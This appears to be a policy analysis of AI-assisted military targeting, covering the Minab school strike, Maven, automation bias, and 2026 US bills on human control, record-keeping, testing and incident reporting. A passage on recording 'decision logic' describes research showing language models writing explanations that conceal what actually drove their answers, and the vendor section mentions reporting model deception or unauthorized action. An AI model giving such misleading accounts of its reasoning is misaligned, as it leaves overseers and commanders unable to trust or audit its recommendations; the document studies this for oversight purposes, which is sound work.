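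The time staff spent confirming each target before it went on the final list is the key figure here, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. In Bloomberg's investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), anonymous officials said the demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalize targets. Work on target lists that used to take staff hours took several minutes in Maven. Preparing a target early helps only if someone checks it again, because a file that was right in 2014 can be wrong by 2026.

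Centcom's civilian-harm team clearly couldn't have kept up. The same officials said Hegseth's cuts had reduced it from ten people to one. Reviewing 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each, 12 hours a day, would take one person 28 days and ten people three.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the war's first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Early reports put the total at 175 or higher, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) noted in March that all counts then came from the Iranian side.

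The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) quotes Associated Press reporting that online maps labelled the school and that it had its own website. A US analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility.

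Within two weeks of the strike, several news organizations reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that Centcom had hit the school by mistake, using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hegseth then announced a full investigation led by a general from outside Centcom and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete for months.

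In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report back until after the November midterms at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. As of early December, there is no public sign of the report, and both chambers' draft defence bills would force its release. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the UN report is not binding.

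Whether AI contributed to the strike depends on what counts as a contribution. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether an AI tool had identified the school as a target, and no public answer has settled the question. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. The anonymous account published in September doesn't describe one either. It says an old database wrongly labeled the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with the other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Given that label, a ranking tool that put the site near the top of the list would be working as designed.

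The officials blamed the way people used the software. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true. The staff may have skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, even though Palantir had never promised that it would.

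These claims come from unnamed people close to an unpublished report, some of whom may want to shift blame from commanders to software. The Hindustan Times and Straits Times articles repeat Bloomberg's findings, so they add no independent support. Just Security also cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, at least one part of the system for catching errors worked.

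### Whether people catch machine errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. People can also assume nothing is wrong because a machine gives no warning, which is roughly what the officials say happened at Minab. This second error is harder to guard against because the screen shows them nothing to question.

Automation bias does more damage the more often the machine is wrong. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Just Security. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent. At the 60 and 84 percent rates, Maven would mislabel 400 of 1,000 objects and the analysts would mislabel 160. A person reviewing Maven's labels would have to catch 240 of its 400 mistakes, or 60 percent, to match the analysts working alone. A reviewer who caught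 only half would leave 200 errors, making the team much faster than the analysts but somewhat less accurate.

Those tests are old, and today's image models are probably much better. But people don't necessarily check a better model more carefully. A reviewer who sees 40 errors in every 100 labels stays alert, but may stop looking if errors drop to one a week.

Language models fail in other ways. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and tests recall of facts, so it is weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would err when working from intelligence files. Kane and Chaudhry's other concern, which is less dated, is that a tired officer may mistake these models' fluent writing, exact coordinates and ranked lists for accuracy.

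The best-known military failure of this kind occurred on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the returning jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the jet's friend-or-foe signal was not working. The operators could have held their fire, but they had very little time and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

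In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

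The participants were members of the public working at a screen, with no one's life at stake, so the experiment can't show how often a trained targeting officer would accept a bad recommendation. The pattern in its results is still a warning for the Pentagon, which is quickly giving AI tools to large numbers of people. A two-hour introductory course might move an officer from mild distrust of AI to too much trust, and the department would still record the officer as trained.

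No official statement about Iran gives the share of Maven's proposed targets that people rejected. That figure alone wouldn't settle how well people check the system, but it would be better evidence than Cooper's assurance that humans always decide.

### How AI could reduce civilian harm

Minab is also a good argument for using more software. People kept the wrong label in the database for years, even though public maps had the information needed to correct it. A computer can compare 1,000 sets of coordinates with every mapped school in Iran within minutes, without the lapses in attention a human analyst might have.

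Palantir has already built something close to this. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported after a demonstration that the company's Collateral Concern Check searches a set distance around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. It always uses the US military's No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected places, and users can add other data. A companion tool can scan photos, social media posts and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians. The magazine's picture of that tool dates from June 2025, eight months before the strike. It is not publicly known whether Centcom had either tool or ran it on the Minab site.

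The customer decides how far from the target to search, which data to use and how often to repeat the check. The No Strike List can be out of date. If the school was missing from the list and nobody had added ordinary online maps, the tool would have reported no concern, giving staff another false all-clear. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for signs that should disqualify it. One person familiar with the work said the feature has already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers.

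Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who ran air operations early in the Afghanistan war, welcomes such tools and argues that slow human approval also does harm. He told the magazine that some targets in Syria in 2015 took more than 45 days to approve because the rules required certainty that no civilian would die. In Afghanistan, strict rules once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and Deptula asks how many people died as a result. Better data could make commanders confident sooner that a strike would not kill civilians.

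Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that works to reduce civilian deaths, also thinks AI could help militaries improve their record, but she sees a tension between the speed it offers and the time needed to understand who lives near a target. Commanders can use the hours that software saves for more checking or for more targets. The anonymous account of Iran and the cut from ten civilian-harm specialists to one both suggest that they mostly chose more targets. No one on the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

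### What an auditor would need to know about one strike

Much of the argument over Minab continues because outsiders have only scraps of the record. An auditor with full access would need to establish these facts:

- who first labelled the site as military, the date of the imagery they used, and each later occasion when someone confirmed the label or let it stand;
- who could read the analyst's remarks from 2019, and whether anyone at Centcom searched the system that held them;
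- which parts of Maven and which AI models handled the site, in which versions, with what inputs and outputs (running the site through today's Maven would prove little, because Palantir has changed it since);
- where the site stood in the ranking, and whether software or a person put it there;
- whether anyone searched for schools nearby, how far out and against which data;
- what the analysts, the lawyer and the commander each had on the screen, when they opened it, what they changed and when they approved it;
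- what warnings anyone raised, and who set them aside and why;
- how many civilians the planners expected to find there at that hour on a Saturday, when Iranian schools are open;
- what US forces saw between the two missiles, which press reports put about 40 minutes apart.

Even a complete file on one strike can't show whether the approving officer properly checked the target. If the file on the Minab school strike showed that she had the page open for four minutes, she might have read it closely or been on the phone. If she had rejected 30 of the 200 other targets she saw that day, and given reasons, the strike would look like a mistake by someone who was checking. If she had approved all 200 at four minutes each, it would look like the result of a process that could not have stopped it. An auditor therefore also needs records of strikes that went well and of targets that nobody struck.

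## Human-control requirements in the 2026 US bills

Between March and June 2026, senators introduced five bills on human control over the US military's use of AI in combat. The Senate Armed Services Committee put large parts of them into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The House passed a looser version, and negotiators are now merging the two.

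### Where the defence bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 4 June, after "politically charged debates" about the Iran war and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee approved its own draft in June by 18 votes to 9, but a motion to move towards debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The Senate had not taken up the bill again by mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's monthly *Defense Readout* (2026).

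Committee staff have therefore been negotiating a compromise without a Senate-passed text. In early December the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that people familiar with the talks expected the final package "as soon as this week". As of 4 December no compromise text is publicly known, nor is it known publicly which human-control provisions survived. Eastland's report concerns three measures on chip exports to China, which did survive. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to strip a similar chip measure from the defence bill, so a committee's support doesn't guarantee that a provision will last.

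Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) names total defence spending, rather than AI, as the hardest issue in reaching a deal, followed by how Congress should respond to possible new military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the NDAA and the defence spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

If Congress enacts nothing by 3 January 2027, both drafts expire and work starts over under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the Senate's AI language, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Missing that deadline would delay the human-control sections but probably not end them, although President Trump could veto a later version.

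### Bans on autonomous weapons and their exceptions

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act relies almost entirely on three bans. The Defense Department could not use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to carry out mass surveillance of people in the United States, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". *AI Guardrails Act*, the summary from Senator Slotkin's office, argues that people must keep some decisions no matter how good the machine is. For all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons, the bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) holds the department to Directive 3000.09 as it stood on 25 January 2023, so loosening the directive would not change that legal duty.

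The defence secretary could waive the weapons ban, but not the other two bans, for a single system for up to a year at a time. Under the waiver clause in the U.S. Congress text, he would have to certify to the defence committees that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely than trained people doing equivalent work to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent".

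This test is harder to pass when the human error rate is lower. Analysts in the early Maven trials mislabelled 16 objects in 100. If officials used that figure, a weapon that picked the wrong vehicle 15 times in 100 would qualify. If the human rate were 2 in 100, testers would need 149 trials in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the weapon was no worse. The test also counts only departures from the commander's intent as errors, so destroying the school at Minab because of the old label would have counted as a success.

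Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is much stricter than Slotkin's bill, under which the secretary would make exceptions himself and certify them to Congress. Gillibrand's bill would stop the department from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions such as jammers and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack. For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the weapon and its mission. The Senate could debate the resolution for at most ten hours and could not amend it, and the permission would lapse after three years.

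### Who approves the system and who answers for the strike

Gillibrand's bill also requires senior approval for "high-consequence" uses of AI, which expressly include recommending targets for lethal operations. Before any unit used such a tool in an operation, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to find in writing that it met the bill's conditions. The approval would cover a type of use rather than each strike, so once a tool for ranking targets was approved, officers could use it on many targets without seeking senior approval again.

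Each approved use would also need an identifiable person, or chain of people, with the authority and "practical ability" to pause or override it. A supervisor with eight seconds to deal with two alerts has the authority but arguably not the practical ability. The same people would also need enough information to understand an important recommendation, but only "to the extent technically feasible". Engineers often can't explain why a large model ranked one target above another, so this clause may require very little.

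Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require the secretary to identify a "designated commander" for each engagement or "class of engagements". This commander would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force and be legally accountable however much AI contributed. The bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the system.

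In a war like the one with Iran, the person responsible under the rule might be the head of Centcom, Admiral Cooper. He could accept responsibility for 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, but he could not have exercised judgment over each one. The rule would give Congress someone to call to a hearing, but it could also place the legal duty to exercise judgment several ranks above the officer reviewing the target file.

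### Definitions and levels of control

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability to understand a weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. The duty covers any autonomous weapon or AI capability that the department develops, buys or operates. Operators would also take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, so that they could still do so when the machine was unavailable or unreliable.

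Two qualifications weaken the definition. The power to step in applies "when appropriate given system design", and the detailed design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Builders could therefore reduce the control the law requires by designing a weapon that allows less of it. For example, if an engineer leaves the radio out of a munition to save weight, nobody can recall it after launch, and the department can argue that recall was never appropriate for that design.

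The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, sorts systems by risk. An autonomous weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk is moderate or high. Any other AI tool is Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal or health data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the tool's mission.

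The sorting is partly meant to reduce civilian harm, but the test for AI tools doesn't mention civilians. A ranking tool that put a bus yard on the strike list would be Level 2 only if officials considered that a severe failure of its mission. The bill calls these categories "levels of human judgment", although they describe risk. The two definitions don't specify what more an operator should do at Level 2 than at Level 1.

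The bill then lists ten exemptions, several of which resemble those in the directive. The tenth allows a weapon that no person continuously monitors if the secretary reviews it and finds it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The secretary must then notify the defence committees, and the exemption takes effect unless any one of them objects within 30 days. Exempt weapons would still be subject to the bill's separate ban on lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment.

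The ninth exemption may matter more for targeting. It exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", although the reviews in Coons's bill cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" in general. The text therefore supports reading a target-ranking tool either as exempt or as a capability subject to review. Schiff's bill contains the same exemption and applies it even to his bans on surveillance. Read literally, it could exempt the data-analysis software that those bans seem meant to restrict.

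A House bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs is aimed more directly at targeting software. For five years, it would require AI-generated targets to be checked against a source that does not use AI, with an exemption for missile defence. The Senate bills mostly leave the choice of source to the operator. But the wrong label at Minab was in an ordinary intelligence database, so the House bill's check could have confirmed the mistake if staff were allowed to use that database as the second source.

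The House's defence bill leaves more to the Pentagon, which would write the rules itself. According to Just Security, section 1524, another Jacobs proposal, would require the department to update Directive 3000.09 to also cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The update would have to address human responsibility and intervention, among other subjects.

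### How the Senate draft combines the bills

Most of the Senate committee's language comes from the Coons–Reed bill, but it also includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Coons and Reed introduced their bill on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its draft, and the Republican majority accepted the language into the base text. Slotkin had told NOTUS that inclusion in the base text meant bipartisan agreement (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

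Section 1647, the main result, requires the department to design and use autonomous weapons and targeting AI so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The definition of this standard, as Just Security quotes it, follows Kelly's, while the two risk levels come from Coons and Reed. The Senate draft also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the law would contain the old undefined standard as well as the new defined one. Personnel would have to learn how to question, override and disengage AI systems.

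Section 1653 is closer to Schiff's approach. It requires regulations that keep every use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. Humans would remain responsible for the use of any weapon, however autonomous.

The Senate draft bans the same three uses as Slotkin's bill but drops her waiver. Just Security considers the draft stronger for this reason, but it may not be in practice, because the secretary needs a waiver only for a weapon that lacks appropriate levels of human judgment, and the department has so far decided for itself what is appropriate. An official who wants to field a doubtful weapon can conclude that the operator's judgment at launch was enough, so the ban doesn't apply. Slotkin's waiver would at least have given Congress a signed admission that the weapon fell short.

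The draft leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. It also departs sharply from her near-ban on autonomous weapons by urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft's effect depends heavily on whether the committee copied the ten Coons–Reed exemptions, which neither Liang nor Just Security addresses.

The bills place all these human-control duties on the Defense Department, usually on the Secretary of Defense specifically, so they cover every vendor's system. They would also affect contracts that vendors have already signed, because a clause allowing "any lawful use" no longer permits a use once a statute forbids it. The duties would not apply to agencies outside the department, such as the CIA, which has carried out drone strikes.

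### One recommended strike under three bills

In the hypothetical port-town strike, software found and ranked the rocket launcher, and a commander approved the attack. Slotkin's bans would not apply to it, because a person chose the target and no autonomous weapon was used.

Under Schiff's bill, the requirements depend on whether the software counts as a weapon system. The bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that cue targets to operators and prioritize them, which describes the ranking tool well. If the department agreed that the tool fit this definition, the secretary would have to designate a commander, who would probably outrank the officer in the room. The tool would also have to give its operators timely feedback on the quality of the data behind its output, which might have shown the commander that the map was five years old. Otherwise, neither requirement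 would apply. The detection model might not be covered in either case, because the bill exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets.

Gillibrand's bill clearly covers the software. It would require a senior official to approve the software's use before the operation. The commander would need training in how the tools fail, some access to the reasons for the ranking, and the practical ability to reject it. Nobody above the commander would have to review the strike.

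The answers change if she instead sends the loitering munition to search ten square kilometres. Slotkin's bill would permit this if her judgment at launch was "appropriate", or if the secretary had issued a waiver. Schiff's would permit it after two senior reviews, if the munition was limited to a set time, area and group of targets. Gillibrand's would forbid it unless Congress had already approved that munition for that mission.

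### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The most obvious objection is that no one can approve each shot at a salvo of missiles arriving in under a minute, and none of the sponsors expects anyone to. Schiff exempts defences against incoming fire where there is no time for individual approval and no foreseeable risk of death or serious injury. Kelly's bill states that it does not prohibit interceptors whose design keeps a human supervisor, and Coons and Reed exempt supervised systems that stop sudden or massed attacks.

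Gillibrand's exceptions are narrower. They cover the defence of bases and crewed platforms, and the interception of surface-to-air missiles. An automatic interceptor that protects a city from ballistic missiles doesn't clearly fit, so it might need a vote of Congress. This would matter for Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield. The administration requested $17.5 billion for it in one part of its 2027 budget, according to Legal 500.

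For offensive strikes, the sponsors can answer that most of the duties in their bills apply before the fighting starts. Reviews, interface design and training may add months to a programme but few seconds to a strike. A delay of months still matters to a department whose secretary wants legal reviews of counter-drone weapons finished in ten days.

A related objection is that an American statute would not bind China or Russia. This objection is hardest to answer when jamming cuts a weapon's radio link. Under Schiff's bill, an uncrewed weapon that loses its link may attack only targets, or apparently types of target, that an operator has already selected. In a war over Taiwan, a jammed American drone might fly past an unexpected missile launcher while a Chinese drone attacked whatever its software identified as hostile.

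In a statement from her office, Senator Slotkin says that the United States must beat China in AI, and that doing so requires limits on the Pentagon's use of it. Responsible Statecraft quotes her describing the limits as "reasonable and not overly dictatorial". Her argument is strongest for unreliable weapons, which can hit friendly forces or the wrong target whatever the enemy does. If an unsupervised weapon proved both accurate and faster, the limits would reduce military effectiveness. The sponsors would then have to argue that human responsibility justifies that loss, as Slotkin's office does most clearly for nuclear launch.

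Critics on the other side think the standards are too vague. Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills fully defines "meaningful human control", although Kelly's comes closest, and asks how much time, information and independence an operator needs, especially when checking hundreds of recommendations at speed. A fixed minimum time in the statute would work poorly, because five minutes is far too long for responding to an incoming missile and may be too short for deciding whether to strike an apartment block. Congress could instead require the department to find out how long each kind of decision takes. Schiff's bill comes close to this by saying that tests of a system "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would require the department to produce that evidence.

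### Approval at the end of a long process

The most serious criticism of the bills, as they apply to AI-assisted strikes, is that they concentrate on the decision to use force, while much of the software's influence comes earlier. Just Security points out that target development is often lengthy, and that AI can introduce errors long before anyone decides whether to attack. Using AI to search satellite images adds little risk if an analyst checks each result. The harder cases fall between that and a weapon that chooses its own targets, and include software that nominates targets, infers people's routines from surveillance data, or recommends how to strike. A commander who sees only the final recommendation may approve it without testing any of the assumptions behind it.

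The criticism is less fair to Gillibrand's bill, which expressly covers the fusion of intelligence for lethal targeting, and to section 1647, which also covers targeting AI. But a bill can cover the software without requiring a person to judge its work at each stage. In the port town, an under secretary could approve the detection model in January and a trained commander could approve the strike in June without anyone in between having to confirm what the yard was for.

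A statute could require a named person to confirm the target's identity before the file entered the ranking tool, and again if the intelligence was older than a set limit. At Minab, that would have forced someone to recheck the old label before the site was added to the first day's list. These checks would take staff time, perhaps thousands of hours in a large campaign. Just Security notes that the bills do not address the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations. A commander could therefore meet every approval requirement in the bills and still order more strikes than her staff could properly check.

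## Records, testing and incident reports in the 2026 US bills

If a commander orders more strikes than her staff can properly check, nobody outside the unit will know unless someone recorded what the staff did. Bills from Senators Adam Schiff, Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand would each require the Defense Department to keep such records. Their bills also cover testing and reports to Congress, as do the Coons–Reed bill and the Senate committee's draft NDAA. Any of these provisions could still drop out of the compromise text.

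### What the department would have to record

Schiff's bill requires records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" for AI-assisted weapons. The records must cover the designated commander's actions and be detailed enough for someone to check afterwards whether the strike complied. Kelly's bill uses almost the same words but applies them to any AI capability the department operates, so it covers a tool that ranks targets whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. But it requires the records only "to the maximum extent practicable".

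Gillibrand's bill would require the department to have logs and record-keeping good enough to support investigations and after-action reviews before a senior official could approve a high-consequence use of AI, such as recommending targets. The bill doesn't list what a record must contain.

For the port-town strike, a record under Kelly's wording should include the images and the map, the detection score of 0.91, the launcher's fourth place among sixty candidates, and the commander's approval at 09:40. Schiff's wording exempts systems that only identify potential targets, so the record might start later. An auditor could then learn that the ranking tool placed the launcher fourth, but not what its detection score was, unless the ranking tool had stored it.

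None of the three bills sets a minimum time for keeping the records. At Minab, a US analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019, seven years before the strike, so a unit that deleted its files after five years would have lost the most important evidence. The bills also don't make clear whether the department must log targets that officers rejected. A rejection is a "human operator action", but Schiff and Kelly want the records for "post-engagement review", which may not cover targets that nobody struck.

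Section 1524 of the House bill would affect records indirectly by extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support software. If the revised directive kept its clause on auditable technology and data, the clause would apply to target-ranking tools for the first time. The department would still decide what "auditable" means in practice.

### Recording a language model's reasons

Neither Schiff nor Kelly defines "decision logic". For an older weapon, the phrase is clear enough. If a ship's gun fires at anything that approaches above a set speed and below a set height, an engineer can store the rule, the two readings and the result. A large language model has no such rule to store, because it generates text from billions of learned numbers. If an officer asks why it ranked the launcher fourth, it generates the explanation in the same way. The explanation might mention an active radar close to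 the harbour when the real cause was the order in which an analyst pasted in the files.

Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but the explanations they wrote didn't mention the pattern. The experiment shows that a model's plausible explanation doesn't prove what caused its answer. It can't show how often a 2026 model would leave out such an influence, because the models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are long out of date.

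An auditor can learn more by running the model again. She could give it the same sixty files a hundred times in different orders. If the launcher dropped to thirtieth place in half the runs, the order of the files affected the ranking, whatever the model wrote at the time. She would need the same version of the model, its settings and outputs, the unit's instructions to it, and the exact inputs, including any documents the software looked up by itself. A record that included the model's explanation but not its version would be of little use, because vendors often replace their models within months. Someone would also have to keep the old version in working order, which none of the three bills expressly requires.

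The explanation is weak evidence of why the model ranked the launcher fourth, but it is still worth keeping. If the commander read it before she approved the strike, it is good evidence of what she knew.

Congress already expects the department to be able to store and analyse this kind of data. Section 1643 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's draft NDAA, would require yearly briefings on how staff use the GenAI.mil platform, including average prompt length, which model users chose, and how often they sent a follow-up question. The most useful equivalent in targeting is how often officers reject the software's recommendations, but Schiff, Kelly and Gillibrand don't ask for that figure.

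### Who would test the systems

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions, would be responsible for much of the testing. The director works in the Defense Department but is independent of the offices that develop and buy weapons.

Under Kelly's bill, the department could not field a weapon able to select and attack targets without human supervision until the director certified it. The review would include a "red team" of testers who act as the enemy and try to jam, spoof or manipulate the weapon. The department would have to retest the weapon after any significant software update. The director's veto is the strongest independent check in the bills, but it would not apply to Maven or to any other software that leaves the decision to a person.

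Schiff's bill makes the director responsible for test standards and for approving test plans for a wider group of AI-assisted weapons. The tests must include realistic civilian presence and behaviour. Systems that only identify potential targets would still need testing, because the bill exempts them from its section on records but not from the one on testing.

The Coons–Reed bill, which supplied most of the Senate committee's language, gives the main review to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The under secretary would verify a system before development and again before fielding, and the test director would ensure it works against an enemy who adapts. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, pressed Anthropic to drop its limits. His job also includes getting new technology into use, though he may still be a conscientious reviewer.

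Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If officials regarded each new language model as a similar variant of the last, a system built on them could go through several models on one verification. The bill requires more testing when a change alters how the system behaves, so a new model might be tested without a new senior review. During a conflict, the under secretary could also waive the updated legal review for more than a year.

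The test office may not have enough people for this work. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. If all of the department's 300 or more AI projects needed new tests every three years, the office would oversee about 100 a year, or roughly two per staff member, in addition to the ships, aircraft and missiles it already assesses. Exemptions would lower that number, and the armed services carry out many of the tests themselves. But neither Kelly's bill nor Schiff's provides staff or money for the extra work, so the office would probably have to do shallower reviews or delay some of them.

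The bills would not require tests to measure civilian harm. Kelly's public benchmarks would cover reliability, robustness, security and how well people and machines work together. The Coons–Reed list includes performance, reliability, effectiveness and suitability. Schiff's bill puts civilians into the test scenario but doesn't require testers to count how many of them the weapon would have hit. A tool that ranks targets could therefore pass by scoring well on speed and on finding launchers, even if nobody had measured how often it recommended striking a school.

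### Incidents, near misses and whistleblowers

Kelly's and Schiff's bills would each create a central repository of incidents and failures. Schiff's would have the test director run it, while Kelly's would make the Secretary of Defense responsible for it and model it on aviation safety reporting. Kelly's bill also covers near misses, so staff would have to report any case in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. An officer in the port town who realised that the "launcher" was a bus and rejected it would have to report the error. Enough of these reports would show what kinds of mistakes people catch, but not how many they miss.

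The Minab strike doesn't fit this category well, because Centcom intended to hit the site. It might count as a "human-machine interaction failure", since some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. The secretary could instead add it as another safety-related event. Kelly's list of reasons to report does not include civilian deaths.

Schiff's reporting rules come closer. Under his bill, the department must give Congress after-action reports on significant operational uses of AI, with a detailed account of any critical incident that killed or injured civilians. It must also assess how effective human oversight was. The department could still argue that a particular strike was not a significant use of AI.

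Both senators also want to protect staff who raise concerns. Kelly would protect operators who report unreliable systems or poor interfaces. Schiff would protect everyone who develops, assesses, deploys or uses military AI. His bill refers to the existing law that protects contractors' employees, so it should cover a vendor's engineers.

But Schiff's bill provides for confidential reporting with an odd exception for "significant misconduct, including violations of law". The exception is probably meant to stop people who break the law from using the rule to hide. Read literally, it could also remove confidentiality from an analyst who reports an unlawful strike, which is when she would need it most.

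### What vendors would have to report

Most of these duties fall on the department. The main duties on vendors are in Gillibrand's bill and section 1634 of the Senate draft. Both would make AI companies report stolen model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), tampering with training data, and worrying behaviour such as deception or unauthorized action. Gillibrand's bill would give them 72 hours to report theft and tampering, and seven days to report newly discovered vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour. Section 1634 would set a 72-hour limit for anything that poses an acute national security risk. It would also make companies certify every 90 days that the information they gave the department about their security and models was still accurate.

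These rules are aimed at espionage, theft and dangerous models. Neither list includes a model that recommends the wrong targets. Such a failure might count as behaviour that threatens the department's operations, but the vendor could report it only if it knew about it. A vendor that can't read the department's prompts, such as Anthropic, would mostly report what it saw in its own laboratory or among its commercial customers. The department would hold the evidence about wrong targets, and these provisions don't require it to share that evidence with the vendor.

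The rules don't cover every vendor either. Section 1634 applies to a company that has or seeks at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department and has spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that uses a model from a company that has. A start-up with a $20 million contract for a detection model it built itself would be exempt, even if that model labelled the yard in the port town. Gillibrand's reporting rule covers only "frontier" models that the defence secretary designates.

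For companies above the threshold, section 1634 requires a main contractor that builds its product on another company's model to report on that model too. The secretary may require the contractor to get the information from the developer. This resembles a flow-down clause, except that the main contractor remains responsible for the report.

Section 1634 sets no penalty of its own for a late or missing report. Under Section 1637 of the same draft, however, a vendor that used government data to train its commercial products without permission could face fines and lose its contract. The committee was evidently willing to write penalties for vendors into the law to protect the department's data.

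### Who could read the reports

The bills send most of this information to committees of Congress.

| Text | What Congress would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff | After-action reports on significant uses of AI, and a list of fielded systems that don't comply | Every six months |
| Kelly | A classified briefing on incident trends, and a summary of autonomous weapons | At least every six months |
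| Gillibrand | Notice of each new category of high-consequence AI | 15 days before first use, or up to 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances |
| Coons–Reed | A report on "the administration of this section" | Every year until 2037 |
| Senate draft, section 1634 | Notice of acute security incidents at vendors | Within seven days of the vendor's notice |

Committees would receive summaries and notices but would have to ask for the files on individual strikes, which the next chairs may be more inclined to do. Adam Smith is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig, and Jack Reed is in line to lead its Senate counterpart. But in a campaign like the one against Iran, with 13,000 strikes, a committee's staff could examine only a few dozen.

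The bills would make very little information public. Kelly's bill would require the department to publish its test standards, and Schiff's would require it to publish its ethical principles for AI, with 30 days' notice of any change. No bill requires the department to publish incident counts, test results or the number of strikes in which it used AI. The Senate draft requires a public version of one yearly AI report, but only on competition among suppliers.

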